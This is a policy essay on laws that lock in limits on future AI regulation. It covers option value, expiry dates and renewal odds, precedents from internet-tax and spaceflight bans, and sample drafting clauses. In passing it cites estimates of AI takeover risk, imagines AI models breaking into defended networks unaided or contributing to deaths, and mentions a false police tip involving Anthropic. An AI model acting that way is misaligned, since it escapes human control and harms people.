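By the end of the period, the risk from operating the most advanced model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times to bring it down to the ceiling. If developers put all their computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months. The two promises allow 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule could satisfy both promises.

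One policy that can work is to spend a year on safety research alone and then develop the technology at the original pace. It works only if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

Other forecasters put the danger far lower. Li Gan cites one group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Lower estimates don't change how productive safety research has to be, because the paper lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, but they make the policy less valuable because there is less risk to remove.

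This regulator commits in advance, so it needs less freedom to change its mind than the other models assume, but it must still be able to adopt the rule in time. In the scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month period. The middle estimate of the reversal delay for a statute is 1.5 years, as long as the whole period. If legislators started work on removing a lock when the period began, they might finish after the danger had passed or the catastrophe had happened. The simple formula would also fail here, because the risk is too concentrated for r × D to stay small.

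### If legislators would waste the option

An option has no value if its owner never uses it well. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that not every sequence of decisions is a real option. The owner needs a credible right to act, a limited loss if things go wrong, and a meaningful decision to make later. A legislature that meets for 90 days every two years and rarely reopens old questions may not meet these conditions.

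The formula accounts for this through u, the chance that a free legislature would act. In the invented example, a lock with a $3 billion gain breaks even at a u of 12.5 percent if the delay is six years, and at 75 percent if it is one year. Someone who thinks legislators would ignore good evidence nine times out of ten puts u at 10 percent, and so should accept either lock on these figures.

But an inactive legislature would also pass fewer bad restrictions, which makes the lock less useful. Suppose the $3 billion gain comes from preventing a mistaken restriction that would cost $5 billion a year for six years. There is a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, and a 50 percent chance that legislators would respond to one with the restriction. If legislators are half as likely to respond to either false alarms or good evidence, the lock's gain and cost both halve, so whichever was larger remains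 larger.

The objection holds only if legislators are more likely to respond to false alarms than to real dangers. That may be true in some cases, such as after a frightening crime involving a chatbot. But Arkansas legislators reversed their own law after 13 months when residents showed them a real problem, which is some evidence that it isn't true in general.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that delaying a decision is better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will have become more beneficial. If nobody funds tests, collects incident reports or runs trials, a legislature may know no more in 2030 than it does today. The power to regulate later would then be worth little, and the state might do better to pay for research before debating whether to bar future regulation.

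### If deployment produces the evidence

Supporters of a lock can also argue that it speeds up learning. Some harms appear only when many people use AI in ordinary life, and a lock would let those harms appear sooner. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI might discourage students at first but later give them new ways to learn. A laboratory test could detect the initial discouragement but miss the later benefit.

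This is a good reason not to demand complete evidence before allowing AI into schools. But Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, adds the condition that people must be able to undo the deployment or repair its harms. Otherwise they may learn what went wrong too late to do much about it.

Whether the lock delays lawmakers depends on how much earlier the evidence would arrive with it and how long the lock takes to reverse. Suppose the evidence would appear in 2031 without the lock and in 2029 with it. If reversing the lock takes one year, lawmakers can act in 2030, a year earlier than without it. If reversal takes six years, they have to wait until 2035, four years later than without it. More people would also be using the system in the meantime, so each year of delay could do more harm.

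The evidence must also reach someone who can use it, and a right to compute could make it harder for a state to demand a company's records.

### When one enormous loss decides everything

If K is large enough, even a tiny risk can outweigh everything else in the formula. Suppose the irreversible loss is worth $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output, and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. That adds $100 billion a year to the expected harm, and a six-year lock would cost $36 billion. Someone could justify almost any answer by raising K, because nobody can measure such a loss or check such a small probability.

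One safeguard is to calculate the cost without K first. In the original example, ordinary losses alone make a six-year delay cost $6 billion, twice the lock's gain, so the lock isn't worth having even if there is no risk of catastrophe. With a one-year delay, ordinary losses cost only $1 billion, and the lock is worth having unless the irreversible risk adds at least another $2 billion. In that case, the decision depends on the estimated risk of catastrophe, and legislators should know that.

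The estimate is also better if it counts only the risk that the blocked restriction would remove. Suppose AI carried a 1 percent yearly chance of a global disaster on the scale of that $1 million billion loss. A Montana rule would do little to prevent it if most developers worked elsewhere. If the rule would cut the risk by a thousandth, r is one in 100,000, and the disaster adds $3 billion to the cost of a six-year lock. Using the full 1 percent as r would add about $3,000 billion. A federal law that stopped every state from acting, without putting a federal rule in place, would justify a larger r.

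Restrictions can also cause irreversible losses, for instance by slowing the search for a vaccine. The formula should therefore use the net change in risk, which could be close to zero or negative. If it included enormous losses on only one side, that choice would determine the result.

Small risks of very large losses still matter. Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large damage justifies slower adoption, even when the expected damage is small, because people may not be able to reverse course. But the damage in their example is at most five times a sector's output, and they acknowledge that their way of weighing losses against income may not suit human extinction.

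Li Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately, without converting one into the other. A legislature could do the same. In the original example, it would report that the six-year lock causes $6 billion in ordinary losses and adds a 0.6 percent chance of an irreversible loss, in return for a gain of $3 billion. Legislators who disagreed about how bad the irreversible loss would be could still use the same figures.

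## Drafting a permission that can be withdrawn

Drafters have more control over how long a lock takes to reverse than over any of its other drawbacks. The most familiar way to shorten that delay is to set an expiry date, like the three-year limit in the June 2026 federal draft. Congress has put expiry dates on two comparable bans, one on state taxes on internet access and the other on federal safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft, but it has repeatedly extended both.

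### Two temporary bans that lasted

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress extended the ban eight times and then made it permanent. In 2004, Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over the safety of people on private spacecraft but postponed most of that authority until 2012. Congress has extended this "learning period" at least seven times.

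The dates in the table come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* and its *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. SpaceNews reported the May 2024 extension.

| Ban | When Congress acted | New end date | What came before or with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet taxes | 1998 | 1 October 2001 | Original ban, with an advisory commission |
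| | 2001 | 1 November 2003 | No other change |
| | 2004 | 1 November 2007 | New definition of internet access; Congress ordered a study |
| | 2007 | 1 November 2014 | Two government reports in 2006 |
| | 2014, twice | 11 December 2014, then 1 October 2015 | Spending bills, with no other change |
| | 2015, three times | 11 December 2015, 22 December 2015, then 1 October 2016 | At least two were in spending bills |
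| | February 2016 | None | Trade bill |
| Spaceflight rules | 2004 | 2012 | Original ban |
| | 2012 | 1 October 2015 | Aviation bill |
| | 2015 | 1 October 2023 | Congress ordered reports on readiness for regulation |
| | 2023 and early 2024 | 1 January, 9 March, then 11 May 2024 | Short extensions |
| | May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Aviation bill, after two reports favoured letting the ban end |
| | December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Defence bill; Congress ordered no new reports |

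The early end dates of the ban on taxing internet access made Congress reconsider it. Some states had begun taxing DSL, a type of broadband, by classing it as a telephone service. In 2004 Congress brought DSL under the ban and let states tax internet phone calls. It also told the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, to study the ban's effects on state revenue and broadband. The office reported in 2006, in time for the next renewal.

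Congress gave the ban much less thought at the later end dates. In 2014 and 2015, it passed five extensions, one of them for 11 days. Most were in bills that funded the government, so a member who wanted the ban to lapse would have had to vote against the whole bill. The auditor's reports were ten years old when President Obama signed the permanent ban on 24 February 2016 (Mondaq, *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent*, 2016).

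The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2014) explains that supporters of the ban on taxing internet access argued it spared businesses paperwork. Opponents objected to the lost revenue and the intrusion on states' control of their own taxes. In *Congress Should End Not Extend the Ban on State and Local Taxation*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wanted Congress to let states decide. It put the potential revenue loss at up to $6.5 billion a year, but that assumes every state and locality would tax internet access, and several states had dropped such taxes voluntarily.

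The spaceflight ban had a more thorough review. In 2015 Congress ordered a series of reports on whether the industry and the FAA were ready for regulation. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published an independent assessment in April 2023 and recommended letting the ban end. The FAA agreed in a report that was due in March 2022 but dated 29 September 2023, two days before the ban was set to expire.

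Every company then flying people commercially in the United States wanted to keep the ban. A SpaceX executive told senators that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage". The advocacy groups National Space Society and Space Frontier Foundation endorsed the May 2024 extension. That December, Congress extended the ban by three more years. An FAA advisory committee of industry representatives and experts later found no "urgent need for a new safety framework", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, updated in November 2026.

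These extensions show that Congress can prolong a ban even after a review recommends ending it. RAND also found no sign that the ban had helped the industry write its own safety standards, which companies said should come before regulation. Still, the extensions aren't evidence that Congress ignored proof of serious harm. No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial spaceflight, although a pilot died on a test flight in 2014.

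### How often expiry ends anything

Most research on expiry dates concerns government agencies. Under the state sunset laws of the 1970s, an agency closed on a set date unless the legislature renewed it after a review. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011) reports that 12 of them had stopped using the process by 1990. The reasons included its cost, lobbying by interested groups and disappointment that so few agencies closed.

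Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, surveyed the results of state sunset laws for Common Cause, the advocacy group that had promoted them. States had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, closing almost one in five and changing about one in three. Closures then slowed, perhaps because states had closed the weakest agencies first. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, counts 271 closures in the first six years and a total of 325 by January 1989. Florida closed 90 agencies under its sunset law but created 104 new ones.

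*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) gives a more recent count. In 11 states, 505 reviews ended 104 boards or laws, or 21 percent. Ohio accounts for most of these terminations because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11 percent.

By contrast, most of the temporary laws in a study of Israel's parliament did expire, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. A legislature may intend some temporary laws to meet a passing need, so nobody has much reason to renew them. A ban on AI regulation would be more like the American agencies, because its beneficiaries would want it to continue.

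The state reviews show how those beneficiaries can dominate. In a third of the states Stephens surveyed, officials heard only from members of the licensed professions about sunset reviews. Hearings usually drew 25 people or fewer. When legislators rejected the reviewers' advice, it was mainly because professional associations pressured them.

Legal scholars disagree about whether expiry dates improve decisions. Gersen argues that temporary laws give legislators set occasions to use more and better information. Kysar (2011) replies that temporary laws tend not to provide better information or more flexibility, because legislators probably can't tell in advance how long a law should last. The spaceflight case supports both arguments, since the end date produced useful reports but Congress still chose a longer ban.

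Expiry dates can also help a bill pass. The abstract of *Short-to medium-term residual effects*, a chapter in a book on temporary laws, says legislatures use such laws partly to reduce opposition. If the sponsors of a permanent ban offer a three-year version instead, a legislator who accepts it should therefore ask how likely the sponsors are to get it renewed.

### The renewal arithmetic

Suppose a ban lasts three years at a time and evidence of harm arrives halfway through a term. The ban will last at least another 1.5 years unless legislators repeal it. At each end date, they renew it with probability q. On average they will renew it q/(1 − q) times before it lapses, and each renewal adds three years. If nobody repeals the ban early, the expected wait in years is:

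**wait = 1.5 + 3q/(1 − q)**

The table also shows terms of one and ten years, with the evidence again arriving halfway through.

| Chance of renewal (q) | One-year term | Three-year term | Ten-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.8 | 4.5 years | 13.5 years | 45 years |

The figure of 0.8 is close to the share of boards and laws that survived review in Baugus and Bose's sample. With this figure and a three-year term, the ban has a 20 percent chance of ending after 1.5 years and a 41 percent chance of lasting more than 10.5 years.

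The table shows a large advantage for a shorter term, assuming that q stays the same. But legislators who have to renew a ban every year may start doing it without debate, as Congress did with the internet ban. If a one-year term raised q from 0.8 to 0.95, the expected wait would be 19.5 years, longer than with the three-year term.

The value of q should be the chance of renewal after the evidence arrives. Past renewal rates mostly reflect votes that legislators took without strong evidence of harm. Suppose legislators would normally renew a ban 90 percent of the time, but only 20 percent of the time once they knew it was blocking a response to a real danger. The expected wait would then be 2.25 years, rather than the 28.5 years implied by the 90 percent rate.

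Evidence may lower q only a little. People can hear a noisy cryptocurrency mine, but they may need an expert to explain a flaw in a hiring system, and the companies that benefit from the ban can hire experts of their own. The chance of renewal may also fall gradually as evidence accumulates. If it is 80 percent at the first end date, 50 percent at the second and 20 percent at each one after that, the expected wait is 5.4 years.

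The formula also leaves out the chance that legislators make the ban permanent, as Congress did with its ban on internet taxes, after which only repeal can end it. A legislator using the formula should estimate that chance separately.

An expiry date makes the most difference where repeal is hardest. It matters less in a Montana statute, which the legislature can already override with an ordinary bill. Repealing a federal ban would usually take 60 votes in the Senate, but one with an expiry date would lapse without a vote. A constitutional amendment that expired after six years could be better still, because its supporters would need another amendment to renew it.

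### Writing the end date

If Montana's legislature passed a temporary right to compute in 2027, it could write:

> This act ends on 30 June 2029. Before then, an agency may prepare and adopt a rule that this act would otherwise block, if the rule takes effect only after the act ends.

The date gives lawmakers the whole 2029 regular session to consider a renewal. If the act ended in December 2028, they would have to hold a special session or let it lapse before the 2029 session began. Supporters could fairly object to the December date, because the act would end without a debate on how it had worked.

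The second sentence of the sample addresses the delay between the end of a ban and a final rule. The FAA cannot propose most rules for the safety of spacecraft passengers until January 2028. In 2023 it expected a final rule to take about five years, including 18 months for advice from a committee. If the other three and a half years begin only when the ban ends, the rule will arrive in mid-2031. An agency that could prepare its rule during the ban would avoid most of that delay, though it might waste the work if the legislature renewed the ban.

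The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds that sunset laws seem to work when the threat of expiry is credible, and recommends requiring a real vote on renewal. A drafter could also require any extension to be passed in a standalone bill, which would keep it out of a budget bill. But unless that rule were in the state constitution, a later legislature could set it aside as easily as any other statute.

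### Severe harms and triggering events

An expiry date treats every danger alike. A drafter who is mainly worried about catastrophes can exclude them from the lock:

> This act does not apply to a restriction that reduces a substantial risk of severe harm that no later change in the law could undo.

The reversal delay for a restriction that qualifies falls almost to zero, apart from any litigation. The law would still bar restrictions aimed at ordinary harms, such as noise or unfair rejections by a hiring system.

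The exception could be too broad. Officials could describe almost any AI rule as a protection against disaster, and if judges accepted every such description, little of the right would remain. The exception could also be too narrow if, like the FRONTIER Act, it counted only large harms from a single incident. The word "severe" lets a judge decide the threshold, which is less predictable than a number but less likely to become outdated.

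Another option is to restore the government's power after a defined event:

> If a national government's testing body reports that an AI model has broken into a well-defended network without human help, or if an AI model contributes to a death, then for three years this act does not apply to restrictions on that model or on models with similar abilities.

Britain's AI Security Institute published results on 1 December 2026 that would arguably have met the first condition. A state with this clause could have begun writing a restriction the next day without first changing its right-to-compute law.

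The spaceflight ban has a trigger of this kind. The U.S. Code (2011) lets the government restrict "design features or operating practices" that have resulted in a serious or fatal injury, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of one. The second condition is valuable because it lets regulators act after a near miss, before anyone is seriously hurt or killed.

Only the 2014 crash of SpaceShipTwo, a Virgin Galactic craft, has met the conditions. It killed one pilot and injured the other. The FAA could have issued a rule but didn't. That may have been the right decision, since the federal accident investigators didn't recommend new regulations either. But a trigger that allows action without requiring it won't help if officials choose not to act. The spaceflight trigger also covers only the feature or practice involved in the accident, so the FAA couldn't respond to an engine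 failure by regulating an unrelated fault in the cabin doors.

A vague trigger may never take effect. In 2017 the FAA listed indicators of whether the spaceflight industry was ready for regulation, such as the extent to which companies share safety data. The FAA set no thresholds for them, and RAND found the measures too poorly defined for a valid assessment. An industry committee said readiness would require routine flights at a substantial rate, "which could take decades". A drafter should therefore name a measurable event and say who decides whether it has happened.

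Even a clear trigger can come too late. If anyone can download a model, thousands of copies may exist before the first death. The event may also go unnoticed, as Anthropic's false police tip did for 72 days. And if legislators regain the power to regulate only after a fatal accident, they may use it in a panic. Triggers based on tests and near misses reduce these problems but don't remove them.

### Acting on weaker evidence for a short time

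A state could keep the strict test for permanent restrictions and accept less proof for brief ones:

> A restriction that ends within one year is valid if credible evidence, including test results and expert forecasts, gives the government good reason to expect serious harm. The government may not repeat it on the same evidence.

This shortens the wait for experts to agree. Officials who thought a model was probably dangerous, but couldn't yet satisfy the strict test, could limit its use now and collect better evidence while the limit lasted. A one-year limit would give them time for some experiments, but six months would be too short for a study like the biology trial with novices.

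Temporary restrictions can also last a long time. A one-year restriction that officials renewed 80 percent of the time would remain in force for five years on average. The sample therefore bars officials from repeating a restriction on the same evidence, though they could get around this by citing a new study that added little. A court would have to decide whether the evidence was really new.

*Regulating in the Dark* (2014), a paper on financial regulation, explains why early restrictions need this time limit. In a fast-changing industry with many unknowns, even well-informed rules are prone to error and may address a problem that has already passed. A company could still go out of business during a mistaken one-year restriction, so the lower standard is easier to justify for restricting one dangerous capability than for halting all AI development.

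### Keeping the power to collect information

A government can't use its option to regulate well if companies hold all the evidence. A right to compute could therefore leave reporting duties outside its strict test:

> Nothing in this act prevents a government entity from requiring incident reports, test results or other records that it needs to assess a risk. The entity must keep trade secrets confidential.

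Reports give a state evidence sooner but don't make the bar on regulation easier to reverse. If a state received reports in 2028 instead of learning of a danger from the newspapers in 2030, it could begin changing the law two years earlier. It would also have more evidence to show a judge if it tried to restrict the model without changing the law.

Companies may resist. Some spaceflight operators told RAND they feared that regulation would force them to reveal commercial secrets and make them less competitive, but RAND found no quantifiable evidence for this. The confidentiality duty addresses part of this concern, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the evidence that the agency keeps secret. The agency could publish summaries that leave out the commercial secrets.

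Information powers fail if an agency collects thousands of reports but doesn't have the staff to read them. They also can't make a company hand over the results of a test it never ran. The duty to provide information could also become a restriction in practice if an agency demanded so many records that a small developer had to close. Limiting requests to what the agency needs "to assess a risk" gives that developer an argument against such demands in court.

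### No payment for changing the law

The reversal delay can be short on paper while reversal is too expensive to attempt, as Oregon's local governments found under Measure 37. A right to compute can rule out compensation in advance:

> This act creates no contract or property right. It does not entitle anyone to compensation if the government repeals it or restricts an activity it protected.

The clause would only stop the act itself from creating a new right to payment. Claims under the state or federal constitution would survive, so a state that seized a company's computers would still have to pay for them.

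It would also make the act less attractive to investors. A company deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a data centre might want compensation or a promise that the centre could keep running. The drafter could offer it a fixed period to adapt, which would protect part of its investment without exempting it forever. The internet tax ban shows how long an open-ended exemption can last. Congress let 13 states keep the access taxes they already had in 1998. Seven were still collecting them in 2016, and the final deadline to stop was 30 June 2020.

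### Using a statute instead of an amendment

The largest reduction in delay comes from leaving the right out of the constitution, since the middle estimate is 5.5 years for an amendment and 1.5 for a statute. A drafter can also prevent accidental conflicts with later laws:

> A later statute prevails over this act even if it does not mention this act. Any rule that the later statute authorises also prevails over this act. Nothing in this act interprets the constitution.

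The second sentence would prevent a conflict like the one in the Hobby Lobby case. In Montana, it would let an agency use new powers over AI even if the legislature forgot about the Right to Compute Act when granting them. The last sentence would keep judges from treating the act as evidence that the constitution already contains a right to compute.

A statute can't protect anyone from a legislature determined to restrict computing, so people who think that protection is the whole purpose of the right will not accept this design. They could propose an amendment with an end date instead, or one that covers only individuals' use of their own computers.

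### Montana's sentence with three exceptions

The sentence below keeps the strict test in Montana's act but adds three of the exceptions:

> A government action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfil a compelling government interest, unless the action:
>
> (a) only requires people to provide information that the government needs to assess a risk;
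>
> (b) ends within one year, is based on credible evidence of serious future harm, and does not repeat an earlier restriction on the same evidence; or
>
> (c) reduces a substantial risk of severe harm that no later change in the law could undo.

The five hypothetical rules show what the exceptions change. As before, these are readings that a judge could reject.

| Rule | Under Montana's sentence | Under the redraft |
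|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Probably valid if narrow | Valid under (a), without proof that the reports are necessary |
| Strict liability for serious injuries | Uncertain | No change |
| Testing for help with biological weapons | Valid if the state can prove the need | Easier to defend under (c), because nobody can recall a published model |
| Six-month halt to a hacking capability | Probably valid if tests show that the model has it | Valid under (b), perhaps on a good forecast alone |
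| Licence to train above a computing threshold | Likely to fail | Still likely to fail, unless the state can show that licensing would reduce a severe and irreversible risk |

Exception (a) helps before anyone knows how serious a danger is. Exception (b) gives the state a year to act while it investigates, and (c) lets it keep a restriction if the danger is both severe and permanent. For an ordinary harm, the state would have to meet Montana's original test by the end of the year or lift the restriction.

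The right would still block some local rules. CubCloud could bring the same case against Missoula's zoning ordinance, because the ordinance has no end date and the noise from a data centre stops when the machines are switched off. Missoula County might defend its one-year pause under (b), but only if it had credible evidence of serious harm when it imposed the pause, and it did not accept its study of the impacts until four months later.

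The exceptions also reduce the cost of a lock that is hard to reverse. In the invented example, a six-year delay cost $12 billion, half of it from irreversible losses. If (c) let the state prevent all of those losses and (b) let it prevent one year of the ordinary ones, the cost would fall to $5 billion. The real saving would be smaller, since officials might not use the exceptions and courts might read them narrowly. The lock's $3 billion gain would also shrink, because the exceptions would let some bad restrictions through.

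Supporters of Montana's act could object that (c) would encourage officials to imagine catastrophes. Courts could use the word "substantial" to limit this, but not as much as they could under strict scrutiny. A legislature that shares this worry could drop (c) and rely on (a) and (b). The state would then have a year to prove that a permanent restriction met the strict test, and would have to change the act if it couldn't.

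### A checklist for judging a bill

These questions apply to a right to compute, a moratorium or any other bill that would make AI harder to regulate later.

- **Who loses power, and who keeps it?** If the bill stops states or cities from acting, check whether a higher level of government could act on the same evidence.
- **How long would reversal take?** Count the votes, and the months until the legislature or the voters could cast them.
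- **Does the bill end by itself?** Look for a fixed date soon after a regular session, and estimate the chance of renewal once evidence of harm has appeared.
- **Can officials prepare while they wait?** A ban on enforcing rules does less damage than a ban on writing them.
- **Can the government still get the evidence?** It may need incident reports and test results that only the companies have.
- **What counts as proof?** The bill should say whether test results and forecasts are enough, at least for a short restriction.
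- **Can anyone act before an irreversible harm?** A trigger that requires a death will not prevent the first one.
- **What would withdrawal cost?** Check for promises of compensation, and for exemptions that would let existing projects continue indefinitely.
- **Would an ordinary statute do?** If it would provide most of the benefit, the sponsors should explain why they need an amendment.
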